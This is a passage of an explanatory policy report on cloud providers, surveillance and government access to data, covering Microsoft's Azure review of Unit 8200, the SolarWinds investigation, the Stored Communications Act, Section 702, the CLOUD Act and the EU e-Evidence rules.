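Globes reports that Israeli defense units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. It adds that those companies are believed to have accepted contracts that make it hard for them to cancel services unilaterally. If so, either company could find the same evidence Microsoft did and have less freedom to act on it.

Many employees and activists thought Microsoft had done too little. No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group of current and former employees, said most of the military contract remained intact, according to a news report reposted by TechYes. In August 2026, organizers still wanted Microsoft to cut its ties to the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

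Human rights groups welcomed the decision but wanted a wider inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter in which it, Amnesty International, Access Now and others urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. In May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF joined another letter asking the company to publish its findings.

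The summary that followed in June contained few new facts about the ministry's use of Azure, but it announced changes in five areas. Microsoft is strengthening its human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and will periodically review how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes. Employees will get more guidance on acceptable use and can report concerns anonymously through a new channel, Trusted Technology Review. Microsoft is also re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. That could be the most important change if clearances stop local staff from telling headquarters what a customer is doing, but Microsoft doesn't say in the summary whether this happened in Israel.

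Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticises the plan for lacking deadlines and details. The group supports a shareholder proposal for a report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work. A similar proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025, and a new vote was due on 8 December 2026.

In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about Microsoft to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), supplied internal Microsoft files. The complaint cites employees' allegations that Microsoft helped remove evidence from European data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Helping a customer move its data is normally routine, but it would be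 more serious if Microsoft's staff knew that investigators might need the data.

A year later, two groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups relied on technical logs from a whistleblower, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say the logs show servers in the Netherlands handling the app's monitoring, security and login functions. Investigators can learn more about what a system does from logs like these than from an invoice, without exposing each user's messages.

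### Reading content on credible suspicion

Microsoft's promise not to read customers' content protects the hospitals, law firms and newspapers that use Azure, and it also protected Unit 8200. It did nothing for the privacy of the Palestinians in the recordings, because they weren't Microsoft's customers. Smith presented the promise and the ban on mass surveillance as two principles grounded in privacy, but in this case the promise made the ban harder to enforce.

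Microsoft could allow itself to read stored files when it has credible grounds to suspect serious abuse, much as its reviewers could already read some flagged prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its platform. A small sample of files would probably have shown within hours whether the unit was storing phone calls. It would have been weaker evidence of mass surveillance, because one recorded call sounds the same whether the army is following a suspect or recording everyone. To tell the difference, investigators would have had to process enough calls to estimate how many people were in them, which would have intruded further on the people they were trying to protect. They might still not have learned how officers used the calls.

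Some inspections would also be dangerous or impossible. Employees who read another state's secrets could face prosecution there. A customer can also encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the keys. Customers with the most to hide are the most likely to do this, so the power to inspect might mainly expose careless or innocent ones.

It is also hard to decide which allegations are credible enough to justify an inspection. A rule that let a provider open an army's files because of a newspaper article might also let it open a newspaper's files because a government accused the paper of terrorism. A safer rule would require supporting evidence from the provider's own records and approval by someone outside the company. The provider could then let the customer choose between a limited inspection and suspension. This would go one step further than Microsoft's invitation to the ministry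 to explain itself, but it would put heavy pressure on an innocent customer that had promised confidentiality to its own clients or sources.

Berger questions whether companies should make such decisions, and asks whether a provider that objects to surveillance on its cloud must also worry about a government's use of Word or Excel. But Berger doubts that courts and security agencies will reliably restrain surveillance in wartime.

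### Who could investigate independently

Covington was an outside firm, but Microsoft chose it, and the same ban on reading content applied to it. Microsoft promised in August 2025 to share the factual findings, then published a short summary. The investors complain that the summary leaves out the methodology and whether the military used surveillance data to choose targets. An investigator would be more independent if someone other than Microsoft appointed them and they could decide which records to examine and what to publish. But if they had access only to the same business records, the same questions would remain unanswered.

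A data-protection regulator has stronger powers, because EU law lets it demand that companies give it access to the personal data they process. It could inspect a sample without giving Microsoft's staff a general right to read customers' files. But regulators may act too late. AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reported in December that the Irish commission was still assessing the complaint, months after the unit had reportedly moved its data. To be useful, a regulator would have to order the provider to preserve a copy of the data within days of a credible report, and decide later whether anyone could open it.

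A state customer can plan for that too. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that foreign lawsuits could force cloud companies to hand over data or restrict services. Unit 8200 went ahead with Azure anyway, but a more cautious agency would keep its most incriminating files out of a foreign company's cloud.

Any investigator would also depend on people willing to talk, since insiders supplied most of what the public knows about this case. Microsoft's new reporting channel allows anonymous reports, but the company runs it. Investor Advocates for Social Justice points out that Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025, and thinks the firings may deter others from reporting abuses internally. Employees would have more reason to come forward if an outside body had a legal duty to protect those who brought it documents.

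## The SolarWinds attackers and the limits of US legal process

In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft knew who its customer was but had to work out what the customer was doing. Investigators of the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion could see much of what the attackers had done, but had to find out who had rented the servers they used, many of which belonged to Amazon.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. The attackers tampered with the process that turned Orion's source code into finished software, and inserted a backdoor (a hidden way in) into updates released between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then picked a much smaller group of victims, stole login details and searched for particular emails and documents. The US government counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims.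 In April 2021, it formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

FireEye, a security company, found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. No government agency had found it. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, testified at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that nearly 100 people exhausted every other lead before they took apart an Orion update containing more than a million lines of low-level code.

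### Why the attackers rented American servers

Once installed, the backdoor waited 11 days and then contacted a command-and-control server, a machine that sends instructions to malware. Senator Richard Burr said at the hearing that AWS had hosted most of the secondary command-and-control servers, all inside the United States. Amazon declined the committee's invitation to testify. Breaking Defense (2021) reports that the Chinese hackers who attacked Microsoft's Exchange email software also leased servers in American data centers.

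American servers helped hide the attackers' activity. Zetter explains in *Mind the Gap* that data moving between two American computers attracts less suspicion than data going straight to Russia or China.

American servers also gave the attackers some legal cover. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and may not freely monitor domestic networks. The FBI can investigate in the United States, but it needs legal process. When a senator asked whether the attackers had chosen American servers to avoid surveillance, Brad Smith of Microsoft suggested they had, calling the choice "sort of an I.Q. test" that they seemed to have passed.

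The attackers also used a different internet address for each victim, so finding one server didn't expose the others. Mandia said FireEye had shown the addresses from its own case to Microsoft and US intelligence agencies, which had not seen them before.

### A gap in the law, or poor use of it

General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2021 that the United States had a "blind spot" because attackers could rent an American server, use it and take it down before the FBI could get a warrant. He didn't ask for new powers, and he said the law was right to keep his agencies out of domestic networks. According to The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a ‘blind spot’ for detecting attacks* (2021), he suggested that better information sharing or customer identity checks might help.

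Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, wanted to go further. In an example he gave Zetter, the NSA sees large amounts of data moving from an American computer to one in Europe, and from there to St Petersburg. It suspects espionage but doesn't know who is using the American machine. Gerstell proposed letting an agency monitor that one machine without a warrant for up to 72 hours. The agency would have to delete the data after a set time and could use it only to determine whether a foreign adversary was launching attacks from the machine.

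Critics replied that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) already lets the FBI monitor a target in an emergency for up to seven days before it applies to a court. Gerstell said he knew of no case in which the FBI had used this power against such a hack, because it requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Investigators often want to examine the server to find that out. But an expert on the FISA court told Zetter that the requirement exists for good reason, since without it the government could monitor American computers just to see what their users were doing.

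Gerstell identified a real but narrow gap. His proposal would not have uncovered the SolarWinds intrusion, because nobody knew which server to examine. Honest companies can also produce the traffic in his example. A backup service with machines in Virginia and Frankfurt, for example, might have customers in St Petersburg. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, warned that an agency might end up monitoring a presidential campaign's computer. He preferred the identity checks in Executive Order 13984, which he thought would push foreign hackers onto servers abroad, where the NSA needs no FISA order. Zetter points out that hackers could still hijack verified customers' servers.

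Other critics thought the government had used its existing powers poorly. Senator Ron Wyden said it could already watch all the data entering and leaving federal networks, but had still missed the hackers in nine agencies. Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021) adds that Einstein, the program that monitors those networks, was never designed to stop this kind of attack. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Daily Beast that it made little sense to expand surveillance that hadn't worked in the government's "own backyard". Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that federal agencies had neglected basic security, and that the Department of Homeland Security could already work with private companies against domestic attacks.

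Wyden gave the example of the Internal Revenue Service, which had installed Orion on a server without internet access, so the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. Mandia said FireEye ran more than 600 test break-ins a year and a firewall, which filters traffic between networks, had never stopped one. This doesn't really answer Wyden's example, because an isolated server is much harder to control remotely than one behind a firewall that lets some traffic through.

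Warnings also moved slowly within the government. Smith said that Microsoft's contracts forbade it to tell one federal agency that hackers had attacked another, so it had to ask each victim to pass the news on. The government could fix this problem by changing its contracts, but more surveillance wouldn't have solved it.

### From an internet address to a person

If a hospital discovered that its computers had sent patient records to an address belonging to an American cloud provider, the FBI would usually seek information from the provider under the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law governs what providers may and must disclose. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* covers compelled disclosure, and its *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) covers voluntary and emergency disclosure.

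| Step | What it requires | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | A request from a government body | No data yet, but the provider must keep what it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked again |
| Subpoena | Usually relevance to an investigation, without a judge's approval | Name, address, connection times, network addresses, type and length of service, and means of payment |
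| Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other records without content, such as which machines the server contacted |
| Warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Content, including files, messages and prompts |
| Emergency disclosure | The provider's good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure | Content and records related to the emergency, if the provider agrees |

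An FBI agent should send the preservation request first, because the other steps take time. If the attacker had also used a hosted AI model and the provider normally deleted prompts after 30 days, a request on day 20 could stop their deletion. With a renewal, the provider would keep them until day 200. The request doesn't require evidence against the customer, so an agent could have an innocent customer's data preserved on a guess, but couldn't read any of it without taking another step.

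With a subpoena, the agent would learn who had the address at 2:14. The exact time matters because providers reassign addresses, sometimes within minutes. Even if the customer gave a false name, the records of where they connected from may lead to the next machine.

The court order could reveal which other organisations' computers had contacted the rented server. In an ordinary criminal campaign, this might uncover dozens of victims at once, but the SolarWinds attackers used separate addresses, so each server revealed much less. For an AI service, the same kind of order could show which model an account had used and how heavily, without revealing any prompts. A provider can ask the court to narrow an order that covers an unusually large amount of data or would be too burdensome.

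With a warrant, investigators could examine the server's disk for malware and stolen files. The law's text lets the government obtain some stored content with only a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer first. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution required a warrant for stored email, and the Justice Department and large providers have since generally treated content as needing one.

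How the 1986 law applies to AI prompts is less certain. Its rules for remote computing protect content that a provider holds solely for storage or processing, if the provider may not access it to provide other services. A government lawyer could argue that a platform whose staff read flagged prompts doesn't meet this condition. That argument seems weak if staff read prompts only to protect the service, but stronger if the company also uses them to train models. A customer could still make the constitutional argument from *Warshak*.

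The emergency exception lets a provider disclose data without waiting for a court order. It would probably apply if the attack on the hospital had disabled intensive care equipment, but not if a foreign spy had stolen emails. Providers may also disclose what they must to protect their own rights or property. Each year, the attorney general must report to Congress the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received data through emergency disclosures. The report must also summarise the basis for any such disclosure of content if the investigation closed without charges.

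The act is much less strict about disclosure to companies. It lets a provider give customer records, other than content, to anyone outside the government. Contracts and other privacy laws may forbid this, but the act, which is the main US law on stored data, does little to stop a provider from passing a customer's usage figures to a competitor.

All of these steps concern stored data. To read a suspect's communications as they happen, the FBI normally needs a wiretap order, which is harder to get than an ordinary warrant.

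### When the records are gone

Legal process can only produce records that still exist. A customer can rent a cloud server for an hour and then delete it. The provider will still have billing records and perhaps some network logs, but it may soon reuse the disk space, and anything held only in memory disappears immediately. Nakasone's complaint is strongest for these short-lived servers, because the FBI can't have their data preserved if it doesn't know they exist.

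Organisations often discover intrusions after they have deleted the relevant logs. The first infected Orion updates went out in March 2020, and FireEye raised the alarm in December. A victim that kept 90 days of logs could look back only to mid-September and would have lost roughly the first six months.

Attackers can also connect through a chain of rented machines, where each machine's connection logs show only the machines directly before and after it. Suppose a chain has five machines at five providers, each provider keeps connection logs for 30 days, and each takes ten days to answer a subpoena. Even if the FBI sends its first preservation request on the day of the attack, it won't learn the identity of the fifth provider until day 40. The logs from the attack will be gone by then, so the investigation will fail even if every provider complies with the law promptly. If one of the machines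 is a hijacked server, its customer records will lead to another victim.

If the attackers encrypted the server's disk and didn't share the key with the provider, even a successful warrant might yield only data that investigators can't read. A copy of the server's memory might contain the key, but only if the provider made the copy while the server was running and the server didn't use confidential computing.

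In 2023, Chinese hackers stole US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. They read email at 22 organisations, including the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intrusion began in May. The State Department noticed it in mid-June because it had paid for a premium log that recorded when someone opened items in a mailbox, and its staff had written an alert for unusual activity. Customers with cheaper licences didn't have this log, and could have searched their own records without finding any sign of the intruders.

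Microsoft lacked important records too. In September 2023, it said the hackers had probably taken the key through an engineer's account, but that it no longer had logs that could prove this. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft has since given more customers access to detailed logs at no extra charge and extended its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

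Keeping access logs like these for longer is one of the better options for cloud oversight. A record that someone opened message 4,318 at 3 a.m. helps to expose an intruder without revealing the message's contents. Logs also show when people work and which accounts they use, so a provider should still restrict who can search them. But a year of access logs would usually threaten customers' privacy less than a month of stored prompts.

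### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The start-up's name, card number and monthly bill therefore probably have little constitutional protection.

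*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. The FBI had used orders under the Stored Communications Act to get 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government generally needed a warrant for such records, because they gave a detailed account of the suspect's movements and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them. The court said its decision was narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

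A cloud provider holds both kinds of record. An invoice for 46,080 chip-hours looks a lot like a bank record. A year of login addresses for a named engineer, showing when the engineer was at home, at the office or abroad, looks more like the records in *Carpenter*. A sensible rule would require a warrant for the login addresses, even if a lower standard remained enough for the invoice. It would also reduce what a dishonest official could learn about a company's staff from metadata alone.

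The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a provider that scans its customers' prompts for its own reasons doesn't normally violate it. If the government requires the scanning, the provider may count as the government's agent, and the search may then need a warrant. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to drug and alcohol tests that government rules allowed, but didn't require, railways to give some employees. The Court found enough government involvement partly because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results.

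Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse images they find, but doesn't require them to search for such images. Courts have generally treated the searches that providers choose to make as private rather than government searches. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed.

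A law on AI misuse could follow the same pattern. A requirement that providers report serious misuse they discover would probably survive a challenge, but requiring them to search every prompt and send suspicious ones to the FBI would be much riskier, and a court might exclude the resulting evidence from an attacker's trial. An offer like the one in the 2024 Commerce proposal, which would have exempted providers from identity checks if they monitored for abuse, falls in between. Monitoring connection patterns would be easier to defend than reading content.

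### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 of FISA let the government require American communications providers to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. Officials could have used it to get data from a Russian spy's account on an American cloud if they had already identified the user. It didn't allow the NSA to search American servers for unknown intruders.

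In 2022, the FISA court ruled that one company didn't have to comply because it wasn't the kind of provider the law covered. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The company's name is secret, but The New York Times reported that it was a data center. In April 2024, Congress responded by extending the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that is or might be used to carry or store communications. It excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and some community facilities.

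The new definition clearly covered data centers that only house other companies' machines. Read literally, it could also cover an office landlord or a computer repair firm. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could abandon that promise. Congress could remove the risk by naming data centers in the law.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). CBS News reported in *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) that a dispute over Bill Pulte, the newly appointed acting director of national intelligence, threatened the vote on an extension. Sen. Ron Wyden's office warned in *Wyden Calls for Republicans To Put Real Surveillance Reform On the Table* that Pulte and other officials would use the power to intimidate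 and blackmail President Trump's enemies. The Senate voted 47–52 against taking up an extension.

The expiry may not have stopped the surveillance immediately. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) notes that people disagree about what a lapse means in practice. The FISA court approves the program's rules for up to a year at a time, and earlier legislation allows surveillance under an existing approval to continue until that approval expires. But a company might challenge an order issued under an expired law, and new surveillance would have a weaker legal basis.

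In November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pressing for renewal before the new Congress met (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Baratta reports that Himes expected a very different version to pass if they waited. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. As of 8 December, senators were still negotiating a year-end package that might include it. A renewal without changes would presumably bring back the 2024 definition of a provider.

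### The law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses Nakasone's other complaint, that companies have reasons not to tell the government about attacks. Sharing remains voluntary, but the act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information such as malware or the address of an attacker's server with the government or one another. It also gives them some protection under antitrust law. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

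The law would help against an attacker who runs a campaign across several clouds or AI platforms. One provider could give the others the address of a malicious server without waiting for each to receive a subpoena. It is less clear how much of a suspicious customer's prompt history would qualify as threat information. A provider that shared whole conversations could lose the law's protection and expose an innocent customer's work to its competitors.

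Companies also can't rely on the law remaining in force. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an extension to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

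Matishak says the law has already lapsed several times in two years. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise it to share less if its liability protection could lapse again. Making that protection permanent, while keeping the existing duty to remove irrelevant personal data, would help investigators more than most new surveillance powers would and put fewer innocent people at risk.

### Secrecy orders and evidence of abuse

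The Stored Communications Act doesn't require the government to notify a customer when it obtains records that don't include the content of communications. The provider may tell the customer unless a judge issues a secrecy order. To get one, the government has to give the judge reason to believe that notification would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, result in the destruction of evidence, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The FBI can also use national security letters, which demand certain subscriber records without a judge's approval and often come with their own secrecy requirement.

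Keeping a subpoena secret from a cloud customer makes sense when the customer is the suspect. If Amazon had warned the SolarWinds attackers about one, they could have deleted their servers. Secrecy makes less sense when the suspect is an employee of a large company, because investigators could often inform the company's legal department without alerting the employee. The company could then contest an excessive demand.

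Microsoft sued the Justice Department over secrecy orders in 2016. It had received nearly 2,600 in 18 months, about two-thirds of them without an end date. It dropped the case in 2017 after the department adopted a policy generally limiting the orders to one year. In 2021, Microsoft told Congress that it was still receiving 2,400 to 3,500 secrecy orders a year.

Officials can use secrecy to hide questionable demands. While investigating leaks of classified information during President Trump's first term, the Justice Department secretly obtained communications records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff. Its inspector general reported in December 2024 that investigators had chosen most of the staff because they had seen the classified information for work shortly before the press published it. Secrecy orders kept Apple and other companies from telling the people affected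 for years. The department hadn't told the judges who approved the orders that the records belonged to members of Congress and congressional staff.

Providers' transparency reports would not have revealed this. They typically state how many demands a company received, how many accounts these covered and how often the company disclosed data. They can show that a government is making more demands, but not whether it had good reasons for them. US law also restricts companies to broad ranges, such as 0–499, when they report national-security demands, so a provider with one such demand can look the same as a provider with 400.

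A provider also cannot count abuse that happens after it hands over the data. In 2023, the government released a FISA court opinion showing that the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data and other foreign-intelligence records more than 278,000 times. One set of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found the problem in the FBI's search records, which the companies that supplied the data never see.

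Reports would be more informative if they covered what the government did with the data. The attorney general must tell Congress about emergency disclosures in cases that closed without charges, and that rule could extend to subpoenas, court orders and warrants. Officials could publish how many accounts they searched, how many belonged to people they later charged, and how long each secrecy order lasted. An unusually low rate of charges in one office would give an inspector general a reason to examine it, though a low rate wouldn't prove abuse, since investigators have to rule people out.

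## The Microsoft Ireland case and evidence held abroad

An American provider that receives a US warrant may be storing the customer's files in another country. In December 2013, investigators got a warrant for a Microsoft email account that they believed drug traffickers were using. Microsoft found that the emails were in its Dublin data center. It handed over the account records it kept in the United States and asked the court to cancel the rest of the warrant. The court refused and held Microsoft in contempt, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

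US courts read every act of Congress as applying only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and Microsoft relied on this rule. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 didn't mention data abroad. Microsoft argued that copying emails in Dublin would be a seizure in Ireland, so the government should ask Ireland for help under a treaty. Ireland told the appeals court that it would consider such a request quickly.

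The government's lawyers thought the location of the disk was irrelevant. Wall, Blanco and colleagues later described the warrant, in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court, as requiring Microsoft to disclose in the United States emails that it controlled, wherever it chose to keep them. Microsoft's staff could fetch the emails from an American office without help from anyone in Ireland.

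In July 2016, a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. The law firm FaegreBD explains that the court gave these warrants the same territorial limits as a traditional search warrant. One of the judges, Lynch (2016), agreed with the result but thought the government's case was stronger than the main opinion suggested, and asked Congress to revise "a badly outdated statute". He had good reason to ask, because Microsoft chose where to store emails partly by the country that customers entered when they signed up, which it didn't verify. An American fraudster could have put emails beyond the reach of a US warrant by selecting Ireland when signing up.

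The ruling was even harder to apply to Google, which automatically split files into pieces and moved them between countries, so it was sometimes impossible to say which government to ask for the data. In February 2017, a judge in Pennsylvania declined to follow the appeals court and ordered Google to produce emails stored abroad.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Microsoft case, but before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 with Microsoft's support. The government obtained a new warrant under that law, and both sides asked the Court to end the case. The Court did so in April without deciding who was right.

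### What the CLOUD Act requires

Under the main provision, govinfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need the same subpoena, order or warrant as they would for data stored in the United States. The provision also applies to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States to fall under the jurisdiction of its courts.

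The act lets a provider ask a court, within 14 days, to cancel or change a demand for content. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way.

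A government qualifies only if it has signed an agreement with the United States under the act and gives American providers a similar right to object. In June 2025, only the United Kingdom and Australia had agreements (Salgado, 2025, *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*). A provider worried about French law therefore has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American judges may consider foreign law but don't have to defer to it.

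The agreements also lift a ban in US law, which normally forbids American providers to give the content of communications to a foreign government, even for a murder inquiry with no connection to the United States. Under an agreement, British police can send an order directly to Google. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires the partner country to have "robust" legal protections for privacy and civil liberties. Each order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. The partner may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, or use an order to restrict free speech. The US attorney general decides whether a country meets these conditions and must review the decision every five years, but nobody can challenge it in court.

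### Three routes to the same record

The traditional route is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A French judge sends the request to the French justice ministry, which passes it to the US Justice Department. US prosecutors then apply to a US court, which must find probable cause before it orders the provider to hand over content. The evidence comes back through the same offices. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

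A CLOUD Act agreement removes most of these steps. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) analyses the Justice Department's first report on the agreement with Britain. In the first two years, Britain sent American providers 20,142 requests, or about 27 a day, while the United States sent British providers 63. Only 37 of the British requests were for stored data. The rest came under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act and were mostly wiretaps, which treaties had never allowed. The agreement has greatly increased what British investigators can obtain, but Britain kept sending treaty requests at the same rate as before, so it has not yet relieved the slow system it was supposed to replace.

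The European Union's e-Evidence rules have applied since 18 August 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), authorities in one member state can send orders directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The rules cover any provider that offers services in the EU, wherever it keeps the data. A provider that ignores an enforceable order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

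| | Treaty request | CLOUD Act agreement | EU e-Evidence order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The other government | The provider | The provider's office or representative in another EU country |
| Time limit | Usually none | None in the act; normally 7 days for British orders for stored data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Grounds for refusal | Typically harm to national security or other essential interests, or a political offence | The order breaks the agreement's conditions; the US government can also rule that the agreement doesn't apply | Legal privilege, press freedom, a manifest breach of fundamental rights, double prosecution or, for many offences, conduct that is legal in the receiving country |
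| Known volume | British requests unchanged since the agreement | 20,142 British and 63 American requests in two years | No figures yet |

The first annual EU figures can't appear before 2027. Judge-Raza warns in *EU e-Evidence* (2026) that member states are at different stages of readiness, so some orders may go through temporary channels. Much of the work will fall on Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters.

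### A server in Singapore

Suppose an intruder has copied patient records from a hospital in Lyon to a server in Singapore. An American company rented out the server, and its representative for e-Evidence orders is in Dublin. A French investigator wants the server's logs.

The customer's location might prevent an order, even though the server's location doesn't. The regulation covers only data relating to services offered in the EU, and one of its introductory recitals refers to services offered "to the user in the Union". If the intruder rented the server while in Brazil, the provider could argue that this service fell outside the rules. The investigator could reply that the company offers the same service in France. Without the records, the investigator may not know where the customer is, so courts will probably have to settle the question early.

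If the rules do apply, the investigator should first send a preservation order, which a prosecutor can issue for any crime. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, or 90 with an extension.

What happens next depends on which logs the investigator needs:

- The customer's name, payment details and login addresses help to identify the user. A prosecutor can order these for any crime, and the provider has ten days to send them.
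- The provider's network logs show which other machines the server contacted. A judge must approve this order. France must also notify Ireland, unless it has reason to believe that the suspect lives in France and committed the crime there. Ireland has ten days to refuse.
- Logs on the server's own disk come from the customer's software, so they probably count as content. The same French and Irish checks apply, but US law also becomes a problem.

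US law generally lets the provider give the first two kinds of log to a foreign government, because they contain no content, but forbids it to hand over the disk. The provider could file an objection within ten days, which would suspend the order. If the French authorities insisted, a French court would decide whether US law prohibited disclosure and, if so, which country's interests should prevail. The court could still uphold the order, and the provider would then have to break US law or risk a European fine.

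A treaty request to the United States would avoid this conflict. American prosecutors could use a warrant and the CLOUD Act to make the company retrieve the disk's contents from Singapore. Ten months would normally be too long to wait, since the provider might have reused the disk by then. But once France confirms that it has sent the treaty request, the e-Evidence preservation order keeps the data safe until the request is finished. Judge-Raza notes that preservation generally doesn't raise the same problem under US law, because the provider isn't disclosing anything. This combination of fast preservation and slow disclosure may be one of the most useful parts of the new system.

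France could also ask Singapore, whose police could approach the company's local office. This would make the most sense if the American parent didn't control the data.

A British investigator could send the American company an order for the disk directly. But if the intruder had hijacked an innocent American business's server, the investigator would have to ask for the business's consent or make a treaty request, because the agreement doesn't allow Britain to target American companies.

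In an emergency, such as an attack that endangered intensive care patients, the provider would have eight hours to comply with the French order. Ireland could object within 96 hours, in which case France would have to delete the data or restrict its use. The e-Evidence rules don't require a provider to have kept old logs, to record future traffic or to decrypt anything.

### When the powers themselves are the risk

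All three routes give governments access to private data, and the faster ones involve fewer people who could stop a bad request. British officials credit the US agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and identifying 41 threats to life in the first half of 2024. These benefits are substantial, but Salgado points out that the Justice Department's report leaves out how many of the 20,142 requests produced anything useful and how many Americans' conversations the wiretaps picked up. Without those numbers, Congress can't judge whether Britain is using the agreement sparingly.

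In early 2025, news reports revealed that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted phone backups readable. Under the CLOUD Act, an agreement can't require providers to be able to decrypt data, but a partner country can still impose that duty under its own law and then use the agreement to collect the data. The US government had certified Britain's privacy protections only months earlier, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers say UK has ‘gone too far’ by attacking Apple’s encryption* reported that members of Congress wanted the Justice Department to threaten to end the agreement with Britain, which either side can do with 30 days' notice. In August 2025, a US official said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The threat of losing access to American data may have helped, but Congress could easily never have learned of the order because of Britain's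 secrecy rules.

The e-Evidence rules have a different weakness. A government seeking the messages of a journalist who lives in its own country doesn't have to notify the country where the provider has its representative if it says the crime happened at home. The provider can raise a concern about press freedom, but it sees only a short certificate, and the issuing authority decides whether to withdraw the order. If the provider still refuses to comply, the representative's country can decline to enforce the order. This means a second government gets involved in a domestic critic's case only if the provider resists, although it routinely checks cases involving foreign suspects. When the EU adopted the regulation, Finland (2023) called the notification mechanism "still inadequate".

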